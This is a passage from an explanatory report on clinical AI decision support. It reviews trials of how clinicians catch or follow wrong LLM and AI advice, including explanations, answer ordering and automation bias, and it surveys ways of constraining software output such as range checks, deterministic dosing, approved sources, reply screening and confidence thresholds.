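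The reply works well when there is an accepted standard and the doctor has the patient information needed to apply it. Another of Xu's scenarios meets both conditions. An LLM recommends the full dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL, and says the patient does not qualify for a lower dose. The prescribing information halves the dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL. This patient meets all three. The doctor would see the mistake immediately in the prescribing information, but reads the LLM's rationale instead and approves the dose.

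The clinician also has to get the facts from the patient or the record, not from the LLM's account of them. Xu describes a sepsis alert that justifies antibiotics by citing a rise in a patient's lactate from 2.1 to 3.8 in six hours, when the record contains no such values. A clinician who checked the advice against a sepsis guideline, but took the lactate values from the alert, would find that the advice matched the guideline.

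Missing facts are harder to deal with. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about LLMs that triage patients without a clinician, but it cites a relevant test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the testers removed up to 80% of the patient's history, the rate at which an LLM recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. Several of the paper's authors work for a company, Atman Labs. If LLMs behave similarly with the infant's infection, one that isn't given the earlier resistant culture may confidently recommend gentamicin for reasons that match everything in the record. The doctor would have to think of asking for the culture.

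Some decisions have no clear standard. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians complex sepsis cases and asked a panel of five experts to rate the possible treatments. Without AI, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and as a group they chose an average of between seven and eight different treatments per case. A physician in that position has little to check the software's answer against. A clinician also cannot confirm the 8% risk of resistance from any guideline or examination.

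Clinicians can most thoroughly check the answers they could most easily have produced themselves, which limits the software's practical benefit. For example, a doctor who has weighed an infant, opened the protocol and calculated the dose has more or less written the prescription, so the software has saved little time.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

If a doctor cannot check an answer directly, an explanation might still expose faulty reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All participants saw AI predictions for some cases, and 226 also saw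 image explanations of what had influenced the AI. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three cases.

Clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time without AI, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. The standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The explanations did not mitigate that harm, even though they gave clinicians evidence of the model's error. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they highlighted features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

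More recent evidence on image explanations is also discouraging. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

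Favourable results can depend on which advice participants saw. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but its participants saw only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their accuracy, including an explanation that makes them less critical.

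The best recent evidence for explanations comes from a trial of LLM advice that was sometimes wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. Some had no LLM support, while others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no support, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

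Part of this gain may have come from better answers, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the LLM was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They argue that this also removes the cases where the format could make the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for the LLM's errors.

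Their figures on when radiologists followed the advice are harder to reconcile with the idea that reasoning exposes errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether it came with faulty step-by-step reasoning or a faulty brief justification. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time with sound step-by-step reasoning and 94.0% with faulty reasoning. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, the faulty version should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. They may mostly have compared the diagnosis with the scan and the history. However, there were only 20 cases, so some of these percentages are based on very few examples.

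The ranked list did worst, with radiologists who saw it following a wrong top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. This counts against the FDA's 2022 argument that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer presented alone.

Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment doesn't support that argument either. Their physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. They chose optimally 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant, and no format was clearly better than having no AI. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did considerably better than if they had always followed it, which would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation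 was poor, they often did well by choosing a slightly different treatment. Those who saw options to consider tended to pick one of them, good or bad. Several physicians complained that conflicting options were confusing, and a few who saw a single recommendation wrote that it had made them think harder about the patient.

### Forming a view before seeing the answer

A doctor can check the gentamicin dose by working out 35 mg before looking at the screen, which makes the disagreement with the software's 240 mg obvious. This is closer to independent review than looking at 240 mg first and asking whether it seems reasonable, because a doctor who starts from the software's number needs a reason to move away from it.

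A doctor who forms a view first may still move away from it after seeing the AI's recommendation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates on their own and again with AI advice. The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate as a fraction of the initial gap between them, so 0 meant ignoring the advice and 1 meant adopting it. The average was 0.51, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway may be sensible when both estimates are uncertain, but a doctor who did so with the gentamicin dose would order nearly 140 mg, about four times the protocol dose.

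Trials have also compared the two orders directly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) examined whether clinicians made different final decisions about medical images if they had to give an initial diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues later compared the two orders using written cases and 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the LLM's analysis first, 82% when they answered first and then revised, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect only a gap of about 10 points. Physicians who saw the LLM's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

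This result is only weak evidence against forming one's own view first, because the LLM in this trial scored at least as well alone as the physicians did with its help. When the software is usually right, anything that moves physicians towards its answers will raise their average score. The trial provides much less evidence about what happens when the software is wrong, which is when independent review is needed. Even in this trial, seeing the LLM's analysis after answering lowered physicians' scores on those key decisions in 12 cases, while raising them in 52.

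*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less likely to be misled by an AI if they first wrote down their own response to a classroom problem. It also notes that people may become attached to their first answer and reject good advice. The experiment was not done with clinicians, so it is only indirect evidence for medicine, but both effects seem plausible there.

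Whether a doctor should reach a judgment before or after seeing the software's recommendation probably depends on the decision. Working out an infant's dose takes a few seconds and gives the doctor a number to compare with the software's. With a rare disease, the doctor may never think of the diagnosis unprompted, so seeing the software's suggestions early could do more good, even though the doctor's check would then be less independent.

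## How often clinicians catch wrong software advice

Researchers can test independent review directly by mixing wrong recommendations in with right ones and counting how often clinicians reject the wrong ones. The best-known result comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

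| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, which in practice can lead to a biopsy for a healthy patient.

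### Wrong advice from an LLM

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of automation bias in physicians using GPT-4o. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations, while for the other half the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

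*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

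These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis was about 37 points lower in the cases with flawed advice. The effect on physicians who read the advice may have been larger still, since only about 70% of participants consulted the LLM, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. However, the control group received good advice, which presumably raised its scores, so the harm from flawed advice compared with no advice may have been smaller than 14 points.

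*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, compared physicians who saw an AI's suggestions during the consultation with physicians for whom the AI ran in the background with its suggestions hidden. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for those who could not. The difference was not statistically significant. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be doctors and software finding the same cases misleading. Clinician review can't catch a mistake that the reviewer would have made without the software.

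Like that simulation, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes the software made on its own. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the LLM's answer with the guideline or textbook passages it cited. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the LLM's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%).

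That is far better than in the mammography experiment, but the result depended heavily on how physicians judged the citations. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported the LLM's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues had removed the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so the physicians were not simply deferring to a respected source. Often a passage covered the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice the difference. The number of cases is small, and harder questions may have had more convincing citations and also made physicians less sure of themselves. Even so, the result raises a doubt about Criterion 4, which counts showing clinicians the sources in a product's favour.

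Wrong advice from people can have much the same effect. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate regardless of its label.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the software missed

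Researchers call it an error of commission when a clinician follows wrong advice, and an error of omission when a clinician misses something the software did not flag. Omissions are probably harder to catch. A doctor can question a wrong dose on the screen, but a radiologist has to search the whole image to find a tumour that the software left unmarked.

An experiment can detect only the kinds of error that its software could lead clinicians to make. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall), so readers could make an error of commission by accepting the false finding. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and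 only 23% with it.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants assessed images for disease with AI help, and an independent panel of radiologists decided the correct answers. In the 27 images on which the panel's answer was unambiguous, participants over-relied on the AI only by agreeing with it when it had missed disease, which is an error of omission. The AI had correctly cleared all six of the healthy images, so there were no false alarms to follow, and the result does not show that participants were more prone to omission than commission.

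| Study | Wrong output | Error the study could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated BI-RADS categories | Mainly commission |
| Qazi and colleagues | Deliberate errors in LLM recommendations | Mainly commission |
| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* | The AI's own wrong diagnoses | Mainly commission |
| Chanda and colleagues | The LLM's own wrong answers | Commission |
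| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Harmless variations marked as aneurysms | Commission |
| *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* | Disease that the AI had missed | Omission |

The two errors can overlap. A radiologist who accepts a BI-RADS category that is too low has followed wrong advice and may miss a cancer as a result. Most of the experiments tested how clinicians respond to a wrong answer, so there is less evidence about what they do when the software overlooks something. However, *Source-Dependent Deference* cites earlier mammography research in which wrong prompts from computer-aided detection made readers miss cancers that they had read correctly without it.

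### Experience, time pressure and the rarity of errors

Experience seems to help, though how much varies. In the aneurysm study, very experienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable both with and without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% without the AI to 47% with it. Each group contributed only 30 readings, so these results are imprecise. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions affected experienced readers less, but the effect was still large.

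Inexperienced clinicians may also benefit most from AI advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which AI improved the most junior readers' performance the most. A hospital that gives such software to its junior doctors may therefore be giving it to the people who benefit most from it but are least likely to catch its errors.

*Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment in which experts moved about halfway towards the AI's estimates, also counted how often the AI changed an expert's judgement of whether a value was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement 29 times. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the 7% does not mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. The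 experiment also directly measured the effect of time pressure, which left the 7% rate roughly unchanged but made the experts' estimates less accurate.

There is less evidence on workload, since these experiments did not compare busy and quiet shifts. The time allowed suggests how far they were from ordinary practice. Physicians in the GPT-4o trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per written case, with no patient to examine. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that the median whole consultation in Kenyan primary care clinics lasted 11 minutes.

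How often the software is wrong may also matter. The mammography experiment had errors in 30% of its main set, and the GPT-4o trial had errors in half of the cases in one arm. A product that doctors use every day should be wrong much less often, and a doctor who has seen 40 correct answers in a row has less reason to check the next one closely. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern that if AI sorts scans by expected cancer risk, radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call a scan abnormal.

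The best study in which AI errors were rare had a more encouraging result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or about one in 44. The researchers judged that adopting the AI's error had harmed the pathologist's diagnosis in 12 of those 120 readings, or one in ten. Pathologists may have accepted other errors that weren't counted as harm because they would have been wrong anyway. None of these studies presented the same errors at different rates, so clinicians could still be less alert when errors are rare.

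### Evidence in favour of clinicians and software together

Küper and colleagues studied 223 dermatologists in 2025 and found that they relied little on AI advice, though more when it was correct. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts this with its own participants, mostly nurses, who accepted half of the incorrect recommendations in short primary care cases, even though they trusted them less on average than correct ones. The dermatologists were specialists looking at images of skin, which probably made it easier for them to form their own opinion.

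Other research compares clinicians with and without software, regardless of the quality of the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. The combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

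Software usually helps people, but they often fail to correct it when it is wrong or follow it when it is right. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found an example of people failing to follow correct advice. They randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with an LLM as well. The median score was 74% without the LLM and 76% with it, not a significant difference, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. Automation bias is unlikely to explain that result, since physicians who had copied the LLM's answers would have scored much higher.

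In a later trial by the same group, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians using GPT-4 did make better decisions about managing patients, but they took longer. The extra time could be a good sign if they spent it checking the advice.

### Why average benefit and poor detection can both be true

A doctor can make better decisions with software while catching few of its errors. Suppose a doctor working alone makes the right decision for 70% of patients, whether or not the software would be right about them. The software is right for 90% of patients. With its help, the doctor makes the right decision in 90% of the cases where the software is right, but only 30% of the cases where it is wrong. Overall, the doctor is now right for 84% of patients.

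| | Patients | Right decisions, doctor alone | Right decisions, doctor with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 90 | 63 | 81 |
| Software wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 84 |

With the software, the doctor's overall accuracy rises from 70% to 84%, but the doctor makes the wrong decision for seven of the ten patients on whom the software errs. For four of those seven, the doctor would have made the right decision without the software.

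Now suppose the doctor behaves the same way but the software is right for only 70 patients, the same proportion as in the main part of the mammography experiment. The doctor makes the right decision for 0.9 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 72 patients, hardly better than working alone. If the software is right for only 50, as in the flawed arm of the GPT-4o trial, the total falls to 60, and the doctor would do better without it. The doctor catches 30% of the errors in every case, so whether a trial shows average benefit or harm can depend on an error rate that the researchers picked.

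Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well doctors catch errors. In the original example, a doctor vigilant enough to get seven of the ten difficult cases right, instead of three, would score 88% instead of 84%. A small trial could easily miss that difference. The average counts every decision equally, though the harm from four wrong insulin doses could outweigh the benefit of 18 better referrals.

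The dermatology results follow this pattern. After seeing the LLM's answer, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues argue that trials should report accuracy separately for cases in which the software is wrong. A regulator would need that figure to judge review as a safeguard, and combining those cases with the rest hides it.

### Attempts to improve review

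In the GPT-4o trial, flawed recommendations made physicians less accurate even though all 44 had completed the 20-hour training course. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

The same team tested a more specific intervention in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a red, yellow or green light. To produce each rating, the researchers averaged ratings from three LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and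 13.9 points.

This is a useful gain, and probably the best result so far for a measure of this kind. But a physician who rejects advice because of a red light is relying on other software to find the error, so the result is weak evidence about whether the physician's own review has improved. If all the LLMs made the same mistake, the light could be green and discourage the physician from checking. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so either one could have produced most of the benefit.

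Software could instead make clinicians justify a decision before they accept its advice. The dermatology study came close to testing this, because physicians had to judge every cited passage before they could revise their answer. They still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the LLM's wrong answer. The study had no comparison group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether it prevented other mistakes. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing software that requires an explicit check before a physician revises an answer, or that shows whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject. Showing explanations and having clinicians answer before they see the advice, both covered in the previous section, have also produced mixed results.

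A second reader could catch what the first misses, especially if the second has not seen the software's answer. A colleague who sees the same wrong recommendation may also be misled, and Gaube and colleagues' result suggests that presenting the recommendation as a person's opinion would not help. In breast screening, two radiologists often read each scan, and one proposal is to let AI replace one of them as an independent reader.

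*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues more broadly for combining independent judgements from people and AI instead of showing people the AI's advice. The hospital can then use disagreements to identify cases that need a closer look. However, a clinician has to do the whole task without help, and saving clinicians' time is one of the main reasons for buying the software. Independent judgements also don't help when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, as they often did in the simulated consultations.

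### From written cases to patients

Most of these experiments used written cases or stored images, and it is hard to tell which way that biases the results. A doctor with a real patient can repeat a measurement, ask another question or wait for a test result, and so might catch more errors than a doctor who has only a written case or an image. But a doctor in an experiment has no other patients waiting and may know that researchers are studying their decisions.

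The measured rate also depends on who decides the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias*, excluding 23 ambiguous images reduced the apparent rate of over-reliance from 15.6% to 11.4%, even before the researchers replaced the original answers with the panel's. The software also keeps changing. GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1 are no longer the strongest LLMs, and newer ones may make fewer errors that are harder to recognise.

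Some of the best evidence from real practice comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its staff are mainly clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had consulted a tool based on GPT-4o, and judged that the tool had made potentially harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians did not act on these recommendations in 48 visits, partly adopted them in 42 and fully adopted them in 25. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

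Clinicians appeared to reject 42% of the harmful advice. However, when the researchers audited the cases that reviewers had called major, they found that many were matters of judgement. Most involved omissions, such as the LLM endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. In such cases, the clinician made the mistake and the LLM failed to catch it.

In 362 of the visits, the clinicians also kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the LLM had given helpful guidance. Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background and alert clinicians to possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that, in a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with this version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of its authors work for Penda.

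It is less clear whether patients benefited. In the 2026 trial in the same clinics, Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the LLM and enrolled 9,691 patients. Officers with the LLM wrote better notes and treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of patients seen by officers without it. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the LLM, but the difference was not significant.

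A panel also reviewed 1,000 of the LLM's most serious alerts. It rated 918 as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet it judged that the clinician was justified in following or not following the advice in only 284 cases, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions were responses to sound advice. Clinicians in these clinics seem to have underused good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, although one dangerous recommendation could still matter more than many missed improvements.

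The trial found no serious harm caused by the LLM, but it was too small to rule out rare cases. Simulations based on its early results suggested that detecting modest differences in events such as deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

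## How software output is constrained

An output constraint works even if the clinician misses the error, which matters because clinicians accepted many wrong answers in the experiments. The table applies seven common constraints, with invented settings, to the gentamicin example, in which an LLM recommended 240 mg for a 7 kg infant who should have received 35 mg.

| Constraint | What goes in | What the software blocks | What the doctor sees |
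|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Age and diagnosis | Any patient over one year old, or with another diagnosis | "Not for use in this patient" |
| Fixed set of answers | The software's result | Anything not on a short list | "Standard dose", "longer gap between doses" or "ask a pharmacist" |
| Range check | The proposed dose and the weight | Any dose above 6 mg per kg, here 42 mg | A message but no dose |
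| Deterministic algorithm | Weight and kidney test | Any dose that does not come from the formula | 35 mg, with the calculation |
| Approved sources | The doctor's question and the hospital's protocols | Material from anywhere else | The relevant passage, or "no answer found" |
| Second program | The LLM's draft answer | A draft that breaks a rule | A corrected answer or a refusal |
| Confidence threshold | A prediction and a score for its uncertainty | Predictions that are too uncertain | No prediction, and a referral to a specialist |

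The range check, the deterministic algorithm, the second program and possibly the approved sources could have stopped the 240 mg dose. The narrow scope would not have helped, because the software is meant for patients like this infant.

### Narrow scope and fixed answers

IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), has a narrow scope and very few possible answers. The FDA authorised it in 2018 for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. The agency's summary is available in *IDx-DR*, a page by the device software consultancy Innolitics. Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye with one specified model of camera and send them to a server. The software checks the image quality and, if it is too poor, tells the operator how to take better photographs instead of giving a result on disease.

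If the images are good enough, the doctor sees one of two messages, quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*: "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" or "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". The software has no way to suggest a drug, name another disease or offer false reassurance about a symptom.

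The product is also much easier to test because it can give so few answers. The maker ran a study at 10 primary care sites and compared the software's results with gradings by expert readers. The software correctly flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 who did not. The FDA requires the labelling for this type of product to report performance for each output, which a maker could not do for a chatbot that can write anything.

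IDx-DR's software checks image quality itself. The limits on which patients to test are less secure because they appear in the labelling, and staff have to apply them. Those limits are instructions rather than output constraints by the standard used earlier for disclaimers.

Software with a narrow scope can also miss other conditions. IDx-DR does not test for glaucoma, an eye disease that people with diabetes may have a higher risk of developing. A patient with glaucoma could get a correct negative result for retinopathy and wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy. The FDA's summary warns against relying on the software for any disease other than retinopathy.

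### A fixed algorithm for the dose

Glucommander, the hospital insulin software mentioned earlier, uses a deterministic algorithm, which the FDA describes in its summary for file K254102. Innolitics' *Glucommander* dates the FDA clearance to 27 May 2026. The software receives the patient's glucose values, details such as age, weight and height, and settings the prescriber chooses, including a target glucose range. It then uses fixed rules to calculate a rate for an insulin drip or a set of doses to inject. It applies safety limits to each calculation and prompts the clinician to review the case if glucose values pass certain thresholds. A clinician decides whether to accept the recommendation and gives the insulin by hand.

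The algorithm is deterministic, so a maker can test it at its limits, such as the lowest permitted weight with the highest permitted glucose, and expect the same behaviour in hospital. If a product also uses an LLM, perhaps to explain the dose or collect symptoms, the maker can keep the LLM out of the calculation. The LLM could still cause harm by passing a wrong weight to the algorithm.

The summary also lists patients for whom Glucommander is unsuitable, including children under two, people with a known insulin allergy and patients expected to live less than 48 hours. Age is one of the inputs, so the software could block dose calculations for a one-year-old, although the FDA does not say that it does. None of the inputs named in the summary would reveal an allergy or a short life expectancy, so staff probably have to exclude those patients.

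Glucommander classifies a patient who receives more than 500 units of insulin an hour as extremely insulin resistant. It warns the clinician to contact the attending provider about treating the resistance before resuming the program. This involves the provider when the usual rules may no longer apply. "Resuming" suggests that the program pauses, which would make this a constraint, but the FDA does not say whether the software enforces this step or only recommends it.

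The threshold of 500 units an hour is also very high. In the earlier insulin example, the right starting total was 32 units for a whole day, so a clinician could give a patient many times the insulin they need without approaching the threshold. The other safety limits may be much tighter, but the summary does not give their values.

The summary also contains no evidence about patients. The maker, Glytec, applied for clearance to update the software's cybersecurity and to agree on a plan for future changes, and the FDA lists clinical studies as "Not applicable." Under the plan, Glytec may add dose adjustments for nutrition and for insulin still active from earlier doses. That suggests the current rules do not fully account for either, so a dose could follow the rules and still be too high for a patient who has stopped eating.

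### Approved sources and screening programs

Makers can constrain free-text answers by restricting their sources. The maker assembles a library of approved guidelines, and the software searches it for passages that match the clinician's question. In the strictest version, the clinician sees only the passages, word for word, or a message that the library has no answer. This prevents the software from inventing a dosing table, as the LLM did in the gentamicin example.

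In a looser version, an LLM reads the passages and writes an answer from them. This is more convenient, but it directly constrains only what the LLM reads, not what it writes. A separate program can check that each citation refers to a real document in the library. Checking that the passage supports the answer is much harder, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often got this judgement wrong.

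Another approach is to have a second program screen each draft reply. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes an LLM system that interviews patients but must leave any individual medical advice to a physician. Its designers instructed the interviewing LLM not to give such advice but considered this insufficient, partly because worried patients ask for a diagnosis and an LLM trained to be helpful may give one. So a second LLM-based program checks each reply before the patient sees it. If it detects individual advice, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts per turn to limit the patient's wait.

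The screening program needs a working definition of advice. The designers gave it a detailed definition with many examples and refined it using conversations in which medical students had labelled the advice. The program could still pass advice worded in an unfamiliar way or remove harmless information. Rejecting any gentamicin dose above 42 mg is easier, provided the program can find the dose in the text.

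The screener's rule also covers only individual advice, so a reply that misstated a general medical fact without giving such advice would not break it.

### Withholding uncertain answers

A maker can also let the software answer only when its answer seems likely to be right. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should reject a case. Each case gets an uncertainty score, and the software answers only if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it abstains.

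Two measures describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases that the software answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines them formally. Let g(x) be 1 if the software answers case x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ be the loss from an answer f(x) when the truth is y. Then:

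coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the share of answers that are wrong.

In a hypothetical example, software answers 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. After its maker adds a threshold, the software answers 700 cases, gets 35 of those wrong, and withholds an answer in the other 300.

| | Cases | Wrong, or would have been wrong | Error rate |
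|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| Withheld | 300 | 65 | 21.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Coverage is 700/1,000, or 70%, and selective risk is 35/700, or 5%. The error rate among answered cases has halved, but the other 300 cases now need another decision-maker.

Whether patients are better off depends on how clinicians handle those 300 cases. If a clinician gets 10% of them wrong, that adds 30 errors to the software's 35, and the total falls from 100 to 65. If the clinician gets 25% wrong, that adds 75 errors, and the total rises to 110. The threshold reduces errors overall only if the clinician is wrong in fewer than 65 of the 300, or about 22%. This may be difficult because software tends to be uncertain about hard cases, and clinicians may find the same cases hard. A maker who reports only the 5% leaves out the clinicians' errors, which depend on the hospital.

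The right threshold also depends on how bad each outcome would be. In a simple version of Chow's approach, the software should abstain when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the burden of a referral. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a referral, the software should abstain whenever it is more than 5% likely to be wrong, but if a wrong answer is twice as bad, it should answer unless it is more than 50% likely to be wrong.

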